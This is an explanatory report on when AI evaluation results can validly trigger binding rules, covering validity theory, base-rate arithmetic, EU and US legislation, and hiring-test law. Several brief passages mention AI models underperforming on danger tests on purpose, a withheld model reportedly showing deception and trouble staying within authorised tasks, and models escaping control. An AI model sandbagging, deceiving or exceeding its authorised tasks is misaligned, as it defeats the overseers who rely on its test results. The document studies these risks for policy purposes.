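# How much predictive validity an evaluation needs before it can trigger binding AI policy

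## What does it mean for an evaluation to predict, and when is a rule binding?

An AI evaluation is a test whose score people use to judge what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the simplest evaluations, the model answers exam questions, while more elaborate ones have it work through a long task on a computer, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Companies and governments run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry that these models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape human control.

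For a long time, benchmark scores had no legal consequences. Researchers used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule, mainly to find out whether one method worked better than another. Now Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that developers of models in the high-risk class face considerably more obligations. A trigger is a rule under which a test result leads to a duty, a delay or a prohibition. The threshold is the score, or the probability of danger, at which the rule takes effect.

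A trigger is binding when the developer cannot set the result aside at will. A statute enforced by a regulator is fully binding. A company's own safety policy is less binding because the company can usually rewrite it, and advice is not binding at all, however alarming the score. Rules also differ in how much they leave to judgment. An official can discount a score that looks wrong when it is one indicator among several, but an automatic rule applies even if the score is mistaken, so it needs a better test.

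The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, found that evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the OECD.AI post *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. "Real-world performance" could mean several things, and a test that predicts one of them well may barely predict another.

### The links between a score and a harm

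A regulator might delay the release of any model that scores above 80% on a set of virology questions. Its goal is to prevent an outbreak, and it has to make three inferences to get from the score to an outbreak.

The first inference is from score to capability, that a model which answers the questions can also do the work they stand for, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. The second is from capability to use, that a person with the model gets further than the same person would without it. This improvement is called uplift. The third is from use to harm, which requires that some of the people who gain uplift want to hurt others, that they get hold of materials, and that every other safeguard fails.

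Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model may score well only because it memorised the answers. A skilled model may be useless to a novice who does not know what to ask it, and large uplift may go entirely to honest researchers.

Studies differ in how much of the chain they cover. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) limit capability evaluations to the first link, which concerns what a system can and cannot do. They classify "impact evaluations" separately, since these usually involve human subjects and measure the effect of the AI's help as an intervention. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to cover the whole chain, using benchmark scores, uplift studies and reports of real incidents to estimate the quantities in a model of how harm occurs.

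Studies with human subjects can take months, and new models arrive faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes forecasting uplift from cheap benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a preset threshold. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the relation between scores and uplift in older models still holds in the new one, and somebody has to test that assumption.

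The final link depends on numbers that no test of the model contains, such as how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates this with failure rates. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests in each of two categories. If users make a million requests in the first category and a hundred in the second, the same failure rate produces 10,000 harmful answers in the first and one in the second. The paper proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use.

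Scores can correlate weakly with harm even when no single link in such a chain is especially weak. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores correlate at 0.8 with capability, capability at 0.6 with uplift, and uplift at 0.5 with harm. If the relations are linear and each quantity affects only the next, the correlation between score and harm is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, and the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in harm.

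*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies similar arithmetic inside a single evaluation. If generating the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating the users loses 20% of what remains, and judging the answers loses 25% of what remains after that, then at most 42% is left. Caban offers this as a heuristic rather than a theorem, which seems right, since "valid signal" has no agreed unit.

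### Which kind of validity bears on which link

The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of a score for a particular use. Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over how to divide validity into types. Four of those types are useful here, and they bear on different parts of the chain.

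Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks cover the whole domain. It belongs to the first link, and it can fail completely. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that concern the EU AI Act. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A loss-of-control trigger that relied on those benchmarks would therefore have no relevant evidence behind it.

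Construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability or trait its makers say it measures, also belongs to the first link. A construct is something abstract, like mathematical reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert takes much more evidence than concluding that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. That evidence includes showing that scores correlate with other measures of the same ability but not with measures of something else, such as memorisation.

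The remaining two kinds of validity compare the score with something outside the test. Concurrent validity is the score's agreement with a measure that people already have reason to trust, taken at about the same time. For example, a regulator might compare models' scores on the virology questions with their scores on a hands-on planning exercise given in the same week. Depending on the measure, agreement can support the first link or the second, but it doesn't show whether the agreement will last.

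Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a criterion, the real-world outcome of interest, measured later and separately. It is the only one of the four that can reach the far end of the chain, because the criterion can sit at the end of any link. It might be a later uplift trial or a later count of actual attacks. Saying that a test "has predictive validity" is therefore incomplete without naming the criterion, since a test that forecasts success in a laboratory exercise may forecast attacks poorly.

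Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, holds that AI evaluators should give predictive validity a central place in their thinking. A regulator also needs some idea of what a test measures, because a correlation found in last year's models may have depended on how those models earned their scores. A new model may earn the same score in a different way, and a regulator who doesn't know what the test measures can't guess whether the forecast will still hold. Salaudeen and colleagues report, with some sympathy, a version of the opposing view, that evaluators can ignore constructs (the abilities a test is meant to measure) if the score reliably forecasts the outcome.

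### Why reliability is not enough

Reliability is the extent to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) lists the usual ways to estimate it: giving the test twice, giving two equivalent forms, or comparing similar items within one form. When answers need judgment, evaluators can compare different judges' marks. The council recommends reporting the standard error of measurement, which expresses unreliability as a margin around the score. If a model scores 82 with a standard error of 3, its true score plausibly lies between about 76 and 88. A policy trigger set at 80 may then have been met only because of measurement error.

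Poor reliability puts a ceiling on prediction. The attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* sets out, makes this exact:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of test} \times \text{reliability of criterion}}$$

If the underlying correlation is 0.7 and the test and the criterion each have a reliability of 0.6, a study will find a correlation of 0.42. Measurement error in the criterion lowers the observed correlation as much as error in the test does, so a sloppy record of incidents will make a good evaluation look bad.

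High reliability, however, guarantees very little. Caban describes a benchmark of airline-booking tasks on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. A fixed scoring rule would pass that agent on the same tasks every time. Human judges can also agree perfectly and still be wrong if a faulty simulation has distorted the material they are judging. When deployment or legal compliance depends on the scores, Caban wants judges to reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, compared with 0.67 for exploratory work. That is a sensible minimum, but meeting it doesn't show that the score predicts anything.

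### Two hundred models

A trigger turns a score on a scale into a yes-or-no decision. The most useful vocabulary for such decisions comes from medical testing.

Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The base rate, the share of tested models that are dangerous, is 5%. The regulator's evaluation has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the dangerous models, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of the harmless ones.

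| | Truly dangerous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Cleared | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The test catches nine dangerous models and misses one, a false negative. It also flags 19 harmless models, which are false positives. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are truly dangerous, is 9 out of 28, or 32%. The developer of a flagged model could correctly argue that it is about twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous. This happens even though the test is working as expected, because one tenth of the 190 harmless models is more than nine tenths of the 10 dangerous ones. A clearance is much firmer evidence, since only one of the 172 cleared models is dangerous.

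How often the test's flags are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 200 models were dangerous, the same test would be right about 90% of the models it flagged. If only one were dangerous, it would be right about roughly 4%. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example, a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. An 80-year-old man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer, assuming that 80% of men his age have the disease. A 25-year-old man who tests positive has a less than 5% chance of having it.

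The likelihood ratio separates what the test contributes from what one believed beforehand. It is how much more probable a result is if the case is dangerous than if it is harmless. For a flag in the example it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, and it works by multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 9, making them 9 to 19, which is the same 32% probability. A regulator and a developer who disagree about how many models are dangerous can still agree that a flag multiplies the odds by 9.

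By the same formula, a model flagged by two equally accurate tests is dangerous about 81% of the time, because a second test of the 28 flagged models would on average flag about 8 dangerous and 2 harmless ones. This holds only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A second test that tends to make the same mistakes as the first would add much less.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the test flags fewer harmless models but also fewer dangerous ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

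Summary figures like this can make a test look better than it is. If the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an area of about 0.965. In the table above, two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the correlation between being flagged and being dangerous is 0.50, which _Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software_ lists as large under the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention.

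The example also takes as given which ten models are dangerous. A real regulator would have to find this out through a validation study, which compares test scores with the criterion or the best available stand-in for it. The resulting figures can change when the test is used on a different population. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies of medical tests, in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed.

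### What the trigger sets off

Whether 19 false alarms are tolerable depends on what action each one triggers. The possible actions can be roughly ranked by severity.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Can the regulator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff time, some loss of confidentiality | Mostly, though disclosed facts stay disclosed |
| Further testing | Fees, computing time, access for outside testers | Yes, it ends with the tests |
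| Required safeguards | Engineering work, and refusals that hinder honest users | Yes, by lifting the requirement |
| Delay | Lost revenue and position, and benefits that reach users late | In part: the release can go ahead, but the time is gone |
| Prohibition | The whole value of the model | Barely, since the model may be obsolete before an appeal succeeds |

The order is not strict, since a safeguard that cripples a product can be a heavier burden than a two-week delay. But the two ends of the table differ greatly. If the 200-model test triggers only a report, the regulator reads 28 reports and finds nine dangerous models among them, which takes little work. If it triggers a ban, the regulator bans 19 harmless products along with the nine dangerous ones, and whether the rule is justified depends on how much damage those nine would have done.

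This is why we can't say whether a test is valid until we know how it will be used. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The National Research Council likewise holds that each inference from a score, and each specific use of it, needs its own validation. Evidence that justifies asking a developer for a report can be inadequate to justify a ban. A test may correctly rank models from least to most dangerous without showing whether the top one is dangerous enough to stop.

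Making a test binding is a new use of the test. The council warns that students who practise on the actual test items can raise their scores without gaining the skill. With a danger threshold, the developer benefits from a low score instead, and might train a model to do badly on the known questions without reducing its ability. A validation study done when nothing depended on the result cannot rule this out.

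*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, asks three questions: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? A binding rule needs a fourth question, about the action that follows. The imaginary regulator could then make a claim that a study could disprove: among models released next year, a score above 80% on these virology questions predicts a rise in novices' success at a named laboratory task, accurately enough to justify holding a model back for three months.

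## Which AI rules already depend on evaluation results?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States specifies a test and a score above which a developer must hold a model back. Under the AI laws there, a rough measure, usually the amount of computing used to train the model, determines which developers have duties. Those developers then run evaluations, and either they or an official must decide how to respond to the results.

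Several bills in Congress would give officials much more power to act on evaluation results. Few of these rules, in force or proposed, set any standard for the evaluations.

### Europe

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 lists benchmarks as indicators of these capabilities. It also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

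A developer whose model crosses the training-compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it may consider benchmark results, among other factors, when deciding.

A developer in this class must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. An evaluation can therefore lead to a ban in Europe, but only through an official's judgment. "State of the art" is a weak guarantee of quality, since even the best available test may predict badly.

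The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to evaluate their models with high scientific and technical rigour, which the Code breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the model did in the test, not a fault in the set-up such as a broken scoring script. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone else can get the same result by following the same method, so it is close to reliability.

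External validity is closely related to predictive validity, so the Code's external validity requirement is the most direct demand for predictive validity in any rule now in force. But the Code sets no criterion and no minimum. A developer could claim to meet the requirement with either a two-page argument that its test resembles real use or a trial with hundreds of people.

The Code also links test results to decisions. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, explains which it considers acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable after adding a safety margin. In setting the margin, the developer has to allow for the chance that its testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, and consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which is a form of validation evidence. A developer whose earlier forecasts were wrong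 should leave a wider margin, although the Code doesn't include a method for calculating how wide.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

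The developer chooses the tests, the thresholds and how to respond to the results. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but it can't order the developer to hold back a model because of a score. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that drop the ban and follow California's disclosure model. Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

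All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Validity is another argument for this approach, since a state that attaches no penalty to a score doesn't need to know how well the score predicts harm. The drawback is that an alarming result has no legal effect of its own, however good the test.

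### The federal bills

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has been public the longest. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, uses California's figure of 10²⁶ operations and adds tiers based on AI spending and revenue. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must publish a framework containing their own risk thresholds. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire an independent verification organisation, which is a government-licensed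 private assessor.

If the assessor concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

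The assessor's main job is to judge whether the developer has reduced risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This principle is reasonable, but applying it requires numbers that evaluations don't provide. For example, an assessor who knows that a model answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly still has to estimate the chance that it will help somebody kill more than 50 people.

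The bill does contain some quality control. Applicants for an assessor's licence must list their benchmarks and methods and explain how they will keep them up to date. The regulator must find every element of the plan adequate. Assessors must describe their methods and the limits of their work in each report. The regulator can order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, and can revoke the licence of an assessor whose methods have become obsolete.

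None of these provisions requires an error rate or a validation study, although the regulator could add either when it sets the minimum requirements for assessments. A separate clause covers the Secretary's own evidence. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a finding, the Secretary must apply them before issuing the order, but the clause has no effect if no such methods exist.

One ground for revoking an assessor's licence depends on outcomes. The assessor can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. This penalises false negatives that come to light, but the bill has no matching penalty for false positives, so an assessor worried about its licence has an incentive to find fault with every model.

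Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. They also report that none of the three overrides stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have displaced much of what California, New York and Illinois enacted.

The SAFE AI Act would give test results the most force. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presented it in November as a federal minimum that states could exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the sponsors published a full discussion draft on 2 December. Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of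 Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. That would require a measure of capability that keeps the same meaning from one model to the next, which would be hard to get from current benchmarks. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency powers, the strongest in the draft, would begin almost at once, before most of the testing system that should inform them is in place.

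Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a licence for each advanced model before release, and independent organisations would do the verification. An inconclusive test can keep a model off the market under a licensing system, but it favours the developer under an emergency power, because the model stays available unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

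Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. *Politico* obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises these terms. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government would have to show the imminent risk to a court.

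This would be hard to satisfy with a test result. In the example of 200 models, a flagged model had only a 32% chance of being dangerous. If a judge applied the ordinary civil standard, that a claim must be more likely true than false, one flag wouldn't be enough to prove the model was dangerous. Flags from two independent tests would raise the chance to 81%, which might be enough. The government would still need evidence that harm was imminent, and a capability evaluation provides little, because it doesn't measure who intends to misuse the model or when.

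Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft contains sensible policies the company has advocated since June. They disagree partly about whether it is worse to act on a false alarm or to miss a true one. A strict burden of proof protects developers from false alarms, but when the available tests are weak, it also prevents action on most true alarms.

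Senate leaders are negotiating their own bill. It would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The tests that a rule requires may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed. The objection applies at least as strongly to any bill that would use such evaluations to block models.

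Money is part of the problem. CAISI receives $15 million a year, and a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would give CAISI a new task. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill would ensure that federal evaluations before release directly test whether a model can carry out AI research by itself.

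### The White House

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews may be less voluntary than the order suggests, since Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

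They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can catch a developer that skipped a test or misreported a result. Checking whether the test predicts anything is a different job, which requires comparing past scores with later outcomes, using data from more than one company.

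### What companies have promised

The laws that require a safety framework build on documents that the leading developers were already writing, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The details differ, but each document identifies a few areas of severe risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets capability thresholds, which describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous in those areas. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

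Companies normally define a capability threshold in words rather than as a test score. The company chooses relevant evaluations, compares the results with what it would expect from a dangerous model, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or might soon. If it has, the company commits to stronger safeguards before release, and for the most dangerous capabilities, before further development. When the evidence about a model's biological capabilities has been unclear, companies have sometimes added the safeguards as a precaution.

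Such a rule has two thresholds, a test score and the real-world capability that the score is meant to indicate. Validity concerns the link between them. Suppose a company decides that 60% on a troubleshooting test means a model "might" give novices meaningful help. The score is easy to apply, but its link to the help novices would get is an assumption unless the company has studied it.

Test results can stop a release even when no law requires it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

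The decision must have been expensive, which suggests that OpenAI takes these tests seriously. But because the company withheld the model, there is no record of how it would have behaved with millions of users, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests were right or produced a false positive.

### Why training compute comes first

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is now the trigger that AI laws use most. Its great advantage is that a developer can work it out with a simple formula:

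$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

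The developer knows how many operations a training run will use before it begins, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. This figure is more reliable than most evaluations because two competent people will get nearly the same answer. A developer can also make a model do badly on a virology test, but this won't lower the number of operations used to train it.

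Compute is a much worse measure of capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, on several mathematics and coding benchmarks.

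Any fixed training-compute threshold also goes out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't count as training compute.

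The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to set the compute threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, which amounts to requiring high sensitivity and high specificity. The regulator must also take into account improvements in algorithms. These make smaller training runs more dangerous and so are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill authorizes the regulator only to raise it.

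Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the measure is crude. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that governments should use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and shouldn't let it alone decide which safeguards a model needs. This is a good answer to the complaint about false positives, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold faces some paperwork and testing rather than a ban.

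The filter is a weaker answer to false negatives, because a dangerous model that it misses may never reach the better test. In the example of 200 models, suppose a compute threshold selects 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 of the 190 harmless ones (these numbers are invented). The regulator then applies its usual evaluation to those 48. On average it flags about 7 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged models are dangerous, up from one third. But the regulator misses about 3 dangerous models, compared with 1 if it had used the evaluation alone.

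That trade makes more sense if the regulator has other ways to identify small models that need attention. The European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, so it can correct for those the threshold misses. A law that relies on compute alone doesn't allow this, so its threshold needs higher sensitivity.

For each instrument, the table shows what depends on a measurement or test, and what evidence of the test's quality the instrument requires.

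| Instrument | Trigger | Consequence | Validity evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or designation by the Commission | Duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report incidents | State-of-the-art protocols, with no stated accuracy |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer's own risk tiers | The developer proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable | Internal and external validity, reproducibility and a safety margin, with no minimum figures |
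| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for large companies | Published framework, risk summaries and incident reports | No minimum accuracy |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Development of a frontier model | Transparency, frameworks and incident reports | No minimum accuracy |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ operations for coverage, and a finding of imminent catastrophic risk for an order | Temporary suspension or restriction | Methods that the regulator finds adequate, with no error rate |
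| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Blocked release | Left largely to the government's standards |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Independent verification |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Blocked release or use | Proof in court |
| White House measures | A new frontier model, or the 31 December deadline | Federal review, and an external auditor | None reported |
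| Company frameworks | The company's judgment that a model has reached a capability threshold | Stronger safeguards, or a delay | Whatever the company chooses |

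## What must a hiring test show before an employer may rely on it?

Since 1971, American law has required some employers who choose workers by psychological tests to prove that the tests relate to the job. Hiring therefore offers half a century of experience with the kind of evidence that most frontier AI rules don't yet require. In 2026 the federal government has been withdrawing its rules on what that evidence should look like, but the underlying statute is still in force.

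### From valid tests to valid uses

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists treated validity as a correlation. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Suppose an emergency call centre wants a test for hiring dispatchers. It would test the applicants, wait a year, and compare their scores with their job performance. On Guilford's view, the test would be valid if the two correlated.

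This validates the test against a criterion that nobody has validated. If supervisors give their best ratings to friendly people, a test of friendliness will count as valid for hiring dispatchers. Psychologists also wanted to measure traits such as anxiety, for which no single outcome could be the final standard. A committee of the American Psychological Association faced this problem between 1950 and 1954, when it tried to decide what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it.

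Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the committee's answer. They treated predictive and concurrent validity as two versions of one procedure, and reserved construct validity for cases where no independent measure of the outcome was adequate. In those cases, the researcher needs a theory that makes many predictions. If a test measures anxiety, for example, scores should rise before an examination, fall after successful treatment, and have little to do with vocabulary. Each correct prediction supports both the test and the theory, but a wrong one is harder to interpret because the test, the theory or the experiment could be at fault. This reasoning is the basis for their remark, quoted in the first section, about validating inferences and not tests.

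Samuel Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) combined the types of validity into one overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Messick argued that a test goes wrong mainly by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure or by letting something irrelevant affect its scores. A written test for dispatchers could do both if it ignored whether applicants stay calm on the telephone and rewarded fast reading.

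Some psychologists object that Messick's definition, because it covers actions, makes the consequences of testing part of validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Whether anyone should use the test is then a separate question. Their definition is simpler, but a regulator who adopted it would still have to decide whether the test should be used before attaching a penalty to a score.

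Michael Kane turned the theory into a working method in *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992). The person who wants to use a test writes out each step of the reasoning from answers to decision, then looks for evidence on every step, especially the doubtful ones. The call centre's argument might run as follows:

- The markers scored the answers correctly.
- The 40 questions are a fair sample, so another 40 would give much the same result.
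- People who answer the questions well also handle real calls well.
- Hiring only those who score above 28 is a sensible way to fill the posts.

A correlation with job performance supports the claim about real calls. It doesn't explain why the cut-off should be 28 and not 25.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's joint rulebook, follows this approach. It lists five sources of validity evidence, shown here with checks the call centre might make.

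| Source of evidence | What the call centre might check |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the questions cover what dispatchers do |
| Response processes | Whether applicants think about the emergency or just pick the longest answer |
| Internal structure | Whether questions meant to measure the same skill give similar results |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores predict later job performance |
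| Consequences of testing | Whether the test shuts out capable people for irrelevant reasons |

Predictive validity falls under only one of the five kinds of evidence, relations to other variables. The *Standards* don't require all five for every test, since the evidence needed depends on the claim. But an employer who claims that a score predicts performance can't rely only on questions that look relevant.

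### What the courts and the Guidelines required

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. When the law took effect in 1965, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina began requiring new employees in its better-paid departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. It set the pass marks at about the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests alone would have excluded roughly half of them. Black applicants failed more often than white ones. Yet white employees hired under the old rules, many without diplomas, were still doing the work satisfactorily.

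In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes the Court's finding that neither the company's diploma requirement nor its test requirement was "significantly related to successful job performance". The decision created disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the practice is related to the job.

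Four years later, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* tested how good the evidence had to be. Albemarle, a paper mill, hired an industrial psychologist a few months before trial to validate its tests. The psychologist spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that the mill's own managers carried out. They gave the tests to current employees and had supervisors compare pairs of workers and pick the better one. The Court found the study defective on several grounds:

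- One test correlated significantly with the ratings in only three of eight lines of work. Two supposedly interchangeable forms of another test often gave conflicting results.
- Nobody knew what the supervisors meant by "better", so the criterion was too vague.
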